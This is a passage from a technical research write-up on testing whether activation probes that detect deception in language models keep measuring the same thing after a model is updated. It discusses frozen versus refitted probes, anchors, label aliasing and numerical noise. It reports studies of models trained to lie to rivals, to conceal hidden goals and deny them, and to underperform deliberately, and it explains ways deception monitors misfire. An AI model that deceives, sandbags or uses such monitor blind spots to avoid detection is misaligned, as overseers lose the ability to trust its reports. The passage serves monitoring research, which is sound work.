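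Comparing checkpoints on fixed text assumes that a given text has the same value of the measured property for both. This is reasonable for a truth probe and a sentence about the capital of France. It is more doubtful for deception, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and a checkpoint that reads an old transcript isn't the speaker. Fixed text also leaves out whatever the new checkpoint does differently. Suppose reinforcement learning has taught it to hide failed tests in its progress reports. The old transcripts contain no such reports, so the probes could miss all of these reports in deployment while their scores on the transcripts stayed the same.

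The formatting has to be constant too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted truth probes to plain statements and applied them to statements inside a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the probe at layer 56 still had an AUROC of 0.92, but the probes between layers 24 and 30 fell to chance. Even where a probe still separated true statements from false ones, the template shifted its scores by a constant. A release that changes the template would change the text the model reads, even if the statements themselves stayed the same.

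Another option is to instruct both checkpoints to be honest on some prompts and deceptive on others, and to use the instruction as the label. This assumes that they comply equally well. With equal numbers of each instruction, the label is right in a share of cases equal to

½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d is the rate of lying under each instruction, as Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out. Suppose the old checkpoint never lies under the honest instruction and lies 95% of the time under the deceptive one, so 97.5% of the labels are right. If honesty training cuts the 95% to 40%, only 70% are right. For the probe with the ten invented scores, whose true gap between honest and deceptive episodes is 3.5, the gap between the two instructions would fall from 3.3 to 1.4 with no change in the probe. Dropping the episodes in which the new checkpoint declined to lie would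 repair the labels, but it would leave only the scenarios in which it was still willing to.

A game with a known secret lets experimenters label a model's answers as true or false even when the model doesn't follow instructions. In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The experimenter chose the bit, so checking an answer takes no judgment. But a false answer is not always a lie. Two models that Jayabahu trained with rewards answered rivals falsely about half the time because each gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret was.

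Using the game also means assuming that a lie about one bit resembles the lies that matter. The secret bit is in the prompt, so a probe may just be detecting a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and none of the models Jayabahu tested deceived rivals reliably.

If each checkpoint writes its own responses and a person or another model judges them without seeing the probe scores, the test cases do include new behavior. The judge then has to apply the same standard to both checkpoints, which is hard if one of them has become vaguer or more skilled at misleading. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in two ways on documents about a nonexistent company and had a language model judge whether the resulting models treated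 other made-up names as real. The judge reached a verdict on 32% of the answers from one group of models and 71% from the other. The estimated difference in belief between the groups was 60 percentage points with the unclear answers discarded, 44 with them counted as denials, and 25 with each counted as half a belief. All three estimates had the same sign, but an anchor also has to get the size right.

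Ordinary benign traffic is the easiest reference point. If nearly all of it is honest on both checkpoints, and it is the same kind of traffic on both, a rise in its mean score is a shift in the intercept. Alpman set thresholds for probes that detect unsafe requests so that 5% of one set of harmless prompts exceeded them. On a different set, full of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the false-alarm rate was 27%, even for probes fitted on the same model.

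Benign traffic also can't show whether a probe still detects anything. When Alpman set the thresholds so that about 5% of one half of the second set exceeded them, about 5% of the other half did too. Even a random score would pass this test, because the two halves come from the same source. At those thresholds, one method of transferring a probe to a new model caught 81% of unsafe requests and another caught 18%.

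A team can't use an anchor to test the assumption that the anchor itself is constant across model versions, and using single scenarios as anchors for one another is circular in the same way. But the team can compare anchors that would fail for different reasons. If fixed transcripts and the secret-bit game imply the same intercept shift, a shared error is less likely. If the implied shifts differ, at least one of the anchors isn't constant.

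### Two models and two probes

After an update, the team can freeze the old probe or refit it, and the choice affects the result. They can measure how much with a crossed design, scoring the same texts with both probes on both models.

Sturgeon and colleagues did this with truth probes to find out whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that figure's false beliefs as true. For each of 30 personas, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on in-character answers and fitted a new probe to it, using the same statements and settings as before. They then scored 14,400 statements with every combination of model and probe. The table gives the mean scores, where lower means "more false".

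| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

With the original probe, the mean falls by 0.351 from the original model to the fine-tuned one. In the top row, the activations stay the same and the mean falls by 0.426 only because the probe changes. A researcher who measured each model only with its own probe would see the mean go from −0.891 to −1.606 and report a fall of 0.715, though more than half of that comes from swapping the probe.

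With the refitted probe on both models, the fall due to fine-tuning is 0.289 instead of 0.351. The difference between the two estimates, 0.062, is the interaction. To see what it measures, let w and w′ be the weights of the two probes, and h and h′ the mean activations of the two models. Subtracting the four cells from one another cancels the probes' offsets and leaves

interaction = (w′ − w) · (h′ − h)

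The interaction is therefore large only if fine-tuning moved the mean activation along a direction in which the two probes differ. Here the interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but about a fifth the size of the fine-tuning effect, and the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Either probe gives nearly the same estimate of the fine-tuning effect, as long as the same probe scores both models.

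The design separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the probe, but it doesn't show what changed in the model. The fall of 0.351 could mean that the fine-tuned model represents the statements as less true, or that its activations moved for some unrelated reason. To address this, Sturgeon and colleagues used an anchor within the text, a group of claims whose credence is assumed to stay fixed. They paired false claims that a persona would have believed (for Darwin, that an aether transmits light) with false claims on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. After fine-tuning, the rejected claims scored lower and the believed ones barely moved. If the rejected claims are the anchor, all scores drifted downward and the believed claims gained credence. If the believed claims are the anchor, there was no general drift and the rejected claims came to look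 more false. The difference between the two groups holds under either reading, because any shift common to both cancels out.

### Rescaling removes what the test should find

Some training changes the probe direction much more. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. Sturgeon and colleagues found that it rotated the truth direction of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to a cosine of 0.58 with the original. They therefore gave each model its own probe and put the scores on a common scale, on which ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1:

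rescaled score = (s − mean of false) / (mean of true − mean of false)

With η at 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones, the two means are α and α + λ. Substituting s = α + λη + ε gives

rescaled score = η + ε/λ

Rescaling removes both α and λ from the signal, so the new scale has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1 on every model, whatever training did to the original scores. The procedure is sensible for comparing beliefs if ordinary facts are a good anchor, but it assumes equal intercepts and loadings, so it can't test whether they are equal. It would also hide drift in the raw scores that a deployed detector relies on.

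Checking additional statements can show that the assumption fails. In the most heavily trained misaligned models, neutral factual claims rose on the rescaled axis along with denials of historical atrocities, so part of the apparent change in belief came from the whole scale shifting.

The choice of probe and scale can have a large effect on the results. On Qwen3-8B, emergent misalignment raised the rescaled score of false claims that deny atrocities by 0.16 when each model had its own probe, and by 0.52 when the original probe and scale were used for both. On Llama, the increases were 0.29 and 0.48. The direction of the change was the same every time, so it seems safe to conclude that emergent misalignment shifts the truth representation, but the size of the measured shift depends on the probe and scale.

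Open Character Training gives a more awkward case. This method trains a model to follow a written description of a character, first with DPO and then on self-descriptions in the character's voice. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far the persona's false beliefs gained on matched falsehoods at layer 56 of Llama, in three ways:

| Probe | Scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted | Trained model's own true and false means | +0.20 |
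| Original | Original model's means | +0.04 |
| Original | Trained model's own means | +0.39 |

The last two rows use the same direction, so the roughly tenfold difference between them comes from the scale. Presumably the gap between true and false statements along the original direction had become much smaller, and dividing by a smaller gap makes every other difference look larger. A smaller gap means a lower loading, which a metric invariance test should detect, but the rescaling hides it.

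The models' behavior gives some independent evidence about which figure is right. The researchers had each model assert one of its persona's false beliefs, then objected that many experts disagree. The character-trained models maintained the claim 62% of the time, compared with 14% for models given ordinary persona fine-tuning. This result fits a real change in what the model represents better than it fits the +0.04 figure, though maintaining a claim under challenge doesn't prove belief.

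### Frozen and refitted probes

Jayabahu's results are a reason not to compare refitted probes with one another, even though refitting looks safer because the new probe at least suits the new activations. Llama-3.1-8B played the secret-bit game under 15 versions of the system prompt, with the same weights each time. Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on one version and froze it. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe, then tested both probes on the same conversations with rivals.

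The frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 across prompts, while the refitted probes' ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the lowest refitted scores could suggest that some prompts had inverted the model's representation of the truth. On the prompt where the probes disagreed most, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. Jayabahu had fitted both probes only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the game requires are identical, so accuracy on those conversations could not show which of the two a probe had learned to detect.

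Differences in behavior don't explain the spread in the refitted probes' AUROCs. Two prompts produced almost the same rate of lying to rivals, 80.3% and 80.5%, yet their refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Among all 12 pairs of prompts with similar rates of lying, the refitted AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs it could score.

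This experiment shows that a refitted probe's AUROC can fall sharply even when the model's weights stay the same. It isn't evidence about post-training, which does change the weights. A team that refits a probe after an update and sees a drop should score the old probe on the same episodes before attributing the drop to the new checkpoint.

A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu fitted probes on both allies and rivals in the version that stated the bit, then applied them unchanged to the version where the model had to infer it. On one Gemma-2-9B model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The activations still contained the information, but the old direction ranked it backward. Testing the frozen probe shows how the existing detector will behave, but refitting is needed to show whether a linear probe could still work.

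Nutter and colleagues applied frozen truth probes to a model whose weights had actually changed. They trained Qwen3-14B on the documents about the nonexistent company, then tested whether it had also become worse at telling other real things from fictional ones. They asked the model whether each thing was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They also used a probe, fitted to factual statements on the original model, to score statements about each thing's existence. The figures are averages over four trained versions.

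| Average belief that it is real | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real things, from the model's answers | 91% | 92% |
| Made-up things, from the model's answers | 6% | 60% |
| Real things, from the frozen probe | 76% | 60% |
| Made-up things, from the frozen probe | 45% | 50% |

The model separates real from made-up things less well on both measures. The drop in its answers comes from treating invented things as credible, whereas the drop on the probe comes from real things scoring as doubtful.

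A change in the probe could account for part of the disagreement. The averages for real and made-up things moved toward each other, as they would if the probe's loading had fallen, whatever the model believed. The frozen probe's AUROC for separating ordinary true statements from false ones also fell, from 0.98 to 0.90. Those statements had nothing to do with the invented company, so they serve as anchors, and the drop suggests that the probe no longer measured in the same way.

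The answers are not neutral evidence either. A general tendency to reply "real" would raise the figure for made-up things but could hardly raise the figure for real ones, which was already near its ceiling. Nutter and colleagues also sampled free-form replies and had a judge classify them. In those replies, the model treated made-up things as real 58% of the time, so the change in behavior does not depend on comparing two fixed replies. It is harder to say whether the model's beliefs changed, and the labels for a deception probe would depend on that.

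### Changed answers or a lost direction

When a probe predicts a model's behavior, updating the model can lower the probe's accuracy by changing either the activations or the behavior. Alpman separated these two effects for sycophancy, defined as a model switching its answer to match the user's stated opinion, but compared different models rather than checkpoints of one model. Alpman used a rotation fitted on neutral sentences to transfer each probe from a source model to a target model. The table gives the mean AUROC over 12 pairs of models and 300 prompts for the simplest kind of probe, the difference between class means.

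| | Probe | Activations | Whose answers supply the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Source's | Source | Source | 0.781 |
| b | Source's | Source | Target | 0.758 |
| c | Source's, rotated | Target | Target | 0.707 |
| d | Target's own | Target | Target | 0.781 |

The transferred probe's AUROC is 0.074 lower than that of the target's own probe (d minus c). Only the labels change from a to b, and the AUROC drops by 0.023 because the two models give in to the user on different prompts. From b to c the labels stay the same and the activations change, which lowers the AUROC by another 0.051. By this account, 31% of the loss comes from changed labels and 69% from a lost direction.

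These proportions vary with the type of probe and the set of prompts. For logistic regression probes on the same prompts, the labels accounted for 64% of the loss. On a subset of prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' answers, the labels accounted for 98% of the loss for difference-of-means probes and 51% for logistic regression probes. The models agreed on only 70% of the labels in that subset. The whole study covers four models and 32 claims. For difference-of-means probes on all 300 prompts, the confidence interval for the labels' share of the loss includes zero.

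The method is easy to adapt to two checkpoints, and it needs no rotation if the frozen probe fits the new activations as they are. Both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and each one's answers are judged separately. Scoring the probe on the old activations against the new labels gives b, and scoring it on the new activations against the same labels gives c. If b is already low, the new checkpoint deceives on different prompts than the old one did, and the probe may be fine. If b stays high but c falls, the activations have changed so that the probe no longer fits them.

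In Alpman's data, every model served equally often as source and target, so the averages of a and d had to be equal. A checkpoint update runs in only one direction, so d will be lower than a if the new checkpoint's deception is harder to predict. A team should report that difference separately. The split also depends on the order of the steps, so changing the activations before the labels could give different shares.

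### How much scores vary when nothing has changed

Two runs of the same checkpoint do not give identical scores. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. On a graphics processor, that order depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together. The number format also matters, because bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounds more coarsely than 32-bit numbers. A difference between checkpoints needs explaining only if it is larger than this noise.

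Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the noise caused by changing only the batch size and the number format, using 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, not deception. When they read the end of a fixed prompt, 0.076% of their classifications changed between runs, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 classifications changed.

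When the models generated text, rounding changed the probes' verdicts mainly by changing the text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first token in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token the two runs had different tokens in 25%. About 0.1% of verdicts changed where the tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they had diverged.

A team therefore needs a separate noise floor for each anchor. On fixed transcripts, numerical noise is so small that if 2% of verdicts change after an update, the update is almost certainly the cause. On responses the model writes itself, 2% of verdicts could change without any update. To measure the floor, a team can run the old checkpoint twice under realistic serving conditions and compare the two runs the same way it would compare the old checkpoint with the new one. It should compare verdicts episode by episode, because flips in opposite directions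 cancel out in overall accuracy. Khatri found that changes in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine.

Refitted probes need their own noise floor, measured by varying the prompts and training examples. Rerunning the same fit won't provide one. Khatri retrained every probe on the same stored activations with the same random seed and got identical results.

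A difference above the noise can still be too small to matter, so Hollowell set minimum effect sizes before collecting the data for the six-model comparison. For the share of variance on the second main axis of the emotion vectors, the minimum was 1 percentage point. Instruction tuning lowered that share at all three model sizes, by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 points. The combined decrease was statistically significant but below the minimum, so Hollowell did not count it as a change in the geometry.

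## Configural invariance: whether the same construct is there to be read

So far we have assumed that a probe responds to deception on both checkpoints. If it responds to deception on one and to role-play on the other, comparing its loadings or intercepts is meaningless because they describe different constructs. Configural invariance requires that, on each checkpoint, the same probes at the same layers and token positions load on deception and not on rival properties such as the topic, the assigned role, the answer that the instructions call for or the wording of the prompt.

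A set of probes can pass every level of invariance testing and still not measure deception. For example, six detectors that each count a different legal term in the response would give identical scores for both checkpoints on identical transcripts. Because the counts rise and fall together, the software would find one factor, with the same pattern, loadings and intercepts each time. Even a random number generator satisfies Meredith's definition, because its scores have the same distribution regardless of the checkpoint or how deceptive the episode is. Invariance means only that an instrument works the same way for both checkpoints, so evidence that the shared factor is deception has to come from tests that distinguish deception from the rival properties.

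### The procedure

These steps adapt the questionnaire procedure to probes:

1. Refit the probes on each checkpoint with the same prompts, labels, layers and token positions, and score held-out episodes.
2. Plot d′ by layer and by token position for each checkpoint, and look for places where the signal has appeared, vanished or moved.
3. Fit further probes to control labels, both random ones and labels for the rival properties.
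4. Train a classifier on the text alone and compare it with the probes.
5. Run the frozen probes on both checkpoints and fit the factor pattern.

If the refitted probes fail on the new checkpoint, it probably contains no signal that a linear probe can read. One failed refit isn't conclusive, though, because a refitted probe's AUROC can collapse even when the model's weights stay the same, as Jayabahu's prompt experiment showed. A successful refit shows only that a linear probe can read something correlated with the labels.

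To check a rival property r, the team can add it to the measurement model:

s = α + λη + βr + ε

The configural pattern is the set of λ and β that clearly differ from zero. Estimating λ and β separately requires episodes in which either deception or the rival property is present without the other, and honest traffic may contain none.

### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu uses the term "perfect aliasing" for fitting data in which two candidate labels agree on every example. In the secret-bit game, a model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. In the main version, each prompt also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter. The code changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter. With this code and a secret bit of 1, the labels are:

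| Label | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |

The secret bit equals the prescribed answer on every ally trial, so a probe fitted on those trials to detect one gets the same weights as a probe fitted to detect the other.

If the probe's score is λt + βa, where t is the bit and a is the prescribed answer, then with an ally a = t and the score is (λ + β)t, which depends only on the sum of λ and β. A probe with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.1 therefore does as well as one with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.9. With a rival, a = 1 − t and the score is β + (λ − β)t, so when the bit goes from 0 to 1, the first probe's score rises by 0.8 and the second's falls by 0.8. The bit and the prescribed answer are opposite labels on rival trials, and swapping the two classes turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so a probe's AUROCs for the two always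 add up to one on these trials.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations, so the truth was still readable. The 0.006 alone could have been misread as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

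Aliasing doesn't determine which of the two properties a probe will follow. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the bit. Which property a probe follows also depends on the layer. In the models where the final-layer probe ranked rival trials backward, ally-fitted probes at some earlier layers ranked them perfectly.

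It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels, because the mixed probes had about 700 training trials and the ally-fitted ones about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal numbers. The game also has one-letter answers, and the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In the harder version, where the model has to infer the bit, a mixed probe on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is some evidence against plain copying. Even if a probe can read the bit, that doesn't show that the model uses it. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

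Honest episodes alone can't establish configural invariance between checkpoints. A probe could be perfectly accurate on honest episodes from both checkpoints while tracking the truth on one and the expected answer on the other. The team also needs some labeled deceptive episodes from the new checkpoint, which are scarce.

A related problem is that the standard instruction-based training set for deception probes labels examples by whether the instruction was deceptive, not by whether the model lied. Jayabahu fitted probes to such labels in the game and tested whether they could tell false answers from truthful ones when every prompt had a deceptive instruction. Only two of the five instruction wordings produced enough of both kinds of answer to run the test, and the AUROCs for those two were 0.607 and 0.080.

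Laubrock found a case in which post-training changed which property a refitted probe tracked. He fitted truth probes to plain statements that a city is in a certain country. Such a statement is true exactly when the city and country belong together. Negation separates the two properties, since "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true although the city and country don't match. On the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, probes fitted to plain statements ranked the negated ones backward, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. They had apparently learned to detect the match. After supervised fine-tuning, probes refitted in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly, with a d′ of +0.69 and +3.05.

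The training statements and labels were the same before and after post-training, so a team that tested only on plain statements would have missed the change. This is close to a documented failure of configural invariance between two checkpoints, although it involves refitted probes and concerns truth rather than deception. Post-training brought the probe closer to its intended meaning here, but it may not do so for deception.

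### Layers and positions

Laubrock's authorship experiments concern the second step of the procedure. They used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Apertus 1.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3). In each prompt, the text came before the question about who had written it. Laubrock fitted authorship probes at two sites, the tokens of the text and the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. He then tested each checkpoint's probe on the other checkpoint and measured how much d′ fell relative to a probe fitted and tested on the same checkpoint.

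At the text positions, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. Many of those probes were already at the highest d′ measurable with this sample, so they could have become somewhat worse without a visible loss. The short chat messages are more informative because the probes did not separate them perfectly. The largest loss on these messages in any model was 0.16. At the answer position, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

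The signal at the answer position had changed direction, and in four of the six families it had also become harder to detect on at least one of the three collections of texts. In these cases, a probe fitted and tested on the post-trained model did worse at that position than one fitted and tested on the base model. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ fell by 0.90 on textbook summaries and by 0.52 on newspaper articles. OLMo 2 showed no such decline, and Apertus improved on one collection and got worse on another.

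Laubrock copied activations from one checkpoint into the other to find out which token positions carried the change in the models' answers. The base version of Apertus separated human from AI textbook summaries with a d′ of 0.43, and the fine-tuned version with a d′ of −0.04. At layer 16, replacing the base model's activations for the text with the fine-tuned model's left d′ at 0.43, while replacing those for the question and answer cue lowered it to −0.42. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text activations did carry between 22% and 46% of the difference when copied in this direction, but in OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer.

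He also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgments with random labels. The model's answers on newspaper articles had a d′ of −0.06, the same as after the ordinary conversations alone. But the loss from transferring a probe at the answer position was 0.86, compared with 0.22 without the extra judgments. A probe's direction can therefore become outdated at the answer position even when the accuracy of the model's answers doesn't change.

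It is uncertain whether these findings carry over to deception probes, and the answer may depend on which tokens the probe reads. Averaging over the tokens of an old transcript resembles the case where the model reads a text. A probe on the model's reply to a follow-up such as "Did you lie?" reads activations while the model forms an answer, and post-training may affect these more. Tokens the model is generating itself don't clearly match either case. Laubrock also standardized each checkpoint's activations separately, which removes shifts in their mean, so good transfer in his test doesn't mean that an old threshold still works.

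*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared two lie detectors on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. One read the original model's activations, and the other was retrained on the model's activations after preference training. Reassuringly, the paper found no meaningful difference between the two at any target catch rate.

### Control labels and text-only classifiers

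If activations have thousands of dimensions but there are only a few hundred episodes, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it on held-out episodes. The AUROC should be close to 0.5, as it was in Laubrock's experiments. A higher value suggests leakage, for example because near-duplicates of one scenario are in both the training and test sets.

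*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows that passing this control rules out very little. For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, then fitted probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The best AUROC was 1.000 for four models and 0.9997 for the fifth. Shuffled labels gave 0.495 to 0.500, and response length alone gave 0.487 to 0.522. But when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, so the probes depended heavily on the original wording. Rewording the test episodes is therefore a separate control.

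Zolfaghari also trained pairs of models on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with honesty. Probes could tell the two models in a pair apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on, so fine-tuning changes a model's activations detectably whatever it teaches. If a team took most of its deceptive episodes from the new checkpoint and most of its honest ones from the old, its probe could end up detecting the checkpoint instead of deception. To avoid this, the team should use the same ratio of deceptive to honest episodes from each checkpoint, or fit its probes within one checkpoint at a time.

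A text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's performance is possible without the model. In Laubrock's study, a classifier based on word frequencies separated human from AI chat messages with a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for the probes. A probe on the average input embedding, which represents the words before the first layer processes them, reached 1.48. The cues were also specific to the type of text. Probes fitted on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages backward in several models, and word classifiers trained on other news articles did the same, so the reversal came from the texts.

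For deception, the text-only classifier should be given all the text that can influence the probe's activations, including the system prompt. In the instruction-based training set, the response is the same fact under both instructions, so a classifier trained on the response alone would be at chance, while one that was also given the instruction could be perfect. If the text-only classifier does as well as the probe on the test episodes, the probe may still detect something deeper than the text, but the comparison gives no evidence that it does.

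Better evidence comes from cases where the text alone doesn't show whether the model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Each version had its own probe and was asked about its real goal and about goals it didn't have. The denials look alike, but only the denial of the real goal is a lie. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last, which had learned to underperform deliberately in mathematics. When the conversation included an example of that behavior, the last version's AUROC rose to 0.93. *Telling FIBS* suggests that without such a reminder the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial was mislabeled as a lie and the probe was right not to flag it.

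One of the eight versions also shows why it is hard to treat a role as just a nuisance variable. It recommended a fictional cloud provider, and denied doing so on purpose, only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. If the persona for free users really doesn't believe that it recommends the provider on purpose, changing the role changes η. A regression that treated the role as a rival property would then count the probe's correct responses against it.

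### Whether deception is one construct

In the factor model, η is a single number, which would be a mistake if white lies, concealment and sycophancy have little in common inside the language model. Tests across types of deception have produced conflicting results.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. These detectors are whole language models, not linear probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, and combining more datasets did not help. Detectors transferred between situations that looked alike. Training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped with deliberate mistakes at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.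 According to Hopkins and colleagues, *Liars' Bench*, an earlier collection of honest and deceptive responses, had led to the same conclusion.

Inaccurate labels can also cause poor transfer. When a stronger model checked the labels in the Anthropic study, it changed about a quarter of them overall and 46% of the labels for one kind of sycophancy. A model that changes its answer to agree with a user may be unsure rather than lying. But inaccurate labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because detectors trained on labels from the same process reached 0.95 on familiar types.

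Linear probes show a similar pattern. Natarajan and colleagues tested their default probe on ten deception datasets, some of them from *Liars' Bench*. AUROC ranged from 0.374, on factual lies told under pressure, to 0.984, on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. Probes fitted and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe could therefore detect each kind of deception, or at least something correlated with it, but the default probe's direction did not work for all of them. Choosing the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, though the higher figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results.

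A detector can have a high pooled AUROC and still miss one type of deception. If all types share the same honest comparison cases, the pooled AUROC is the average of the types' AUROCs, weighted by their share of the deceptive episodes. Suppose 96% of the lies follow an instruction and the detector separates them perfectly from the honest cases, while 4% are spontaneous and it does no better than chance. The pooled AUROC is 0.98. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports a similar pattern for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where spontaneous lies made up 122 of 2,928 deceptive responses. Across the two model sizes, AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous ones. If post-training made a model less likely to lie when instructed, the pooled AUROC would fall because instructed lies would make up a smaller share of the total, even if the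 probe detected each type as well as before.

Other results suggest that the types do share something. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports experiments with probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that use only a few of the main axes along which the training activations vary. With the right axes, a probe did nearly as well on a new deception dataset as one trained on that dataset. The directions that an ordinary probe weights most heavily appeared to encode surface features of its training set. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, similarly improved transfer by restricting probes to axes that separate honest from deceptive personas. Their sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters with poor transfer between them, while their five deception datasets showed no clear clusters.

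The strongest evidence for a broad detector comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of scenarios. The probes were trained to detect statements that the model believes to be false, which is a narrower construct than deception because it excludes statements that are misleading but true. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on a test in which an agent pursues a hidden side task while doing its assigned work, and performance was still improving at the largest training set size. Perhaps earlier detectors failed to generalize because their training data was too uniform.

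But a detector's success on many kinds of lie doesn't show that they share a single dimension. Some of these probes are small neural networks that combine many layers and tokens, so they could contain several specialized detectors. On Kimi K3, the largest model tested in one family, two such wide-ranging probes scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear probes. On the larger models in the other families, the different designs scored within 0.05 of one another, so the extra capacity isn't always needed.

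*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It argues that a model can have both a general truth direction and domain-specific ones, so how well a probe transfers depends on which of them it has learned. It also reports that post-training substantially reorganizes these directions and moves sycophantic lying further from other types of lying. If the same holds for deception probes, a one-factor model could fit the base checkpoint reasonably well but fail to fit the post-trained one.

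### Fitting the factor pattern

A one-factor model is defensible for a narrow construct, such as false statements on instruction, with several probes aimed at it. For a mixed set of probes, the evidence favors a model with a general factor and additional factors for particular types:

sⱼ = αⱼ + λⱼG + γⱼTₖ + εⱼ

Here G is what all types of deception share, Tₖ is what is specific to type k, and γⱼ is probe j's loading on that type. Psychometricians call this a bifactor model. A modest version for nine probes would have this pattern:

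| Probes | General deception | Concealment | Sycophancy | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three for concealment | Loads | Loads | Zero | Zero |
| Three for sycophancy | Loads | Zero | Loads | Zero |
| Three for honest role-play | Zero | Zero | Zero | Loads |

The general factor is hard to identify from unlabeled scores when the probes cover only two types of deception, so a real set of probes should cover more types or use labels. The role-play probes are controls for non-deceptive behavior.

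The team should choose the pattern on half of the old checkpoint's episodes and confirm it on the other half. It can then fit the same pattern to the new checkpoint, leaving the sizes of the loadings free. The test fails if the new checkpoint needs a different number of factors, if the sycophancy probes no longer load on the general factor, or if the role-play probes start to load on it. The episodes have to include every type of deception in similar proportions on both checkpoints. Otherwise, a type missing from one checkpoint will look like a factor that has disappeared.

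The team has to establish what the general factor measures, because the six counters of legal terms would also produce a strong one. This means estimating each episode's score on the factor and comparing it with independent labels for deception and for the rival properties, on reworded prompts and on cases where the text alone doesn't settle the label. If the pattern holds for concealment but not for sycophancy, the team can compare loadings for concealment but would need new probes before doing the same for sycophancy.

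## Metric invariance: whether scores rise with deception at the same rate

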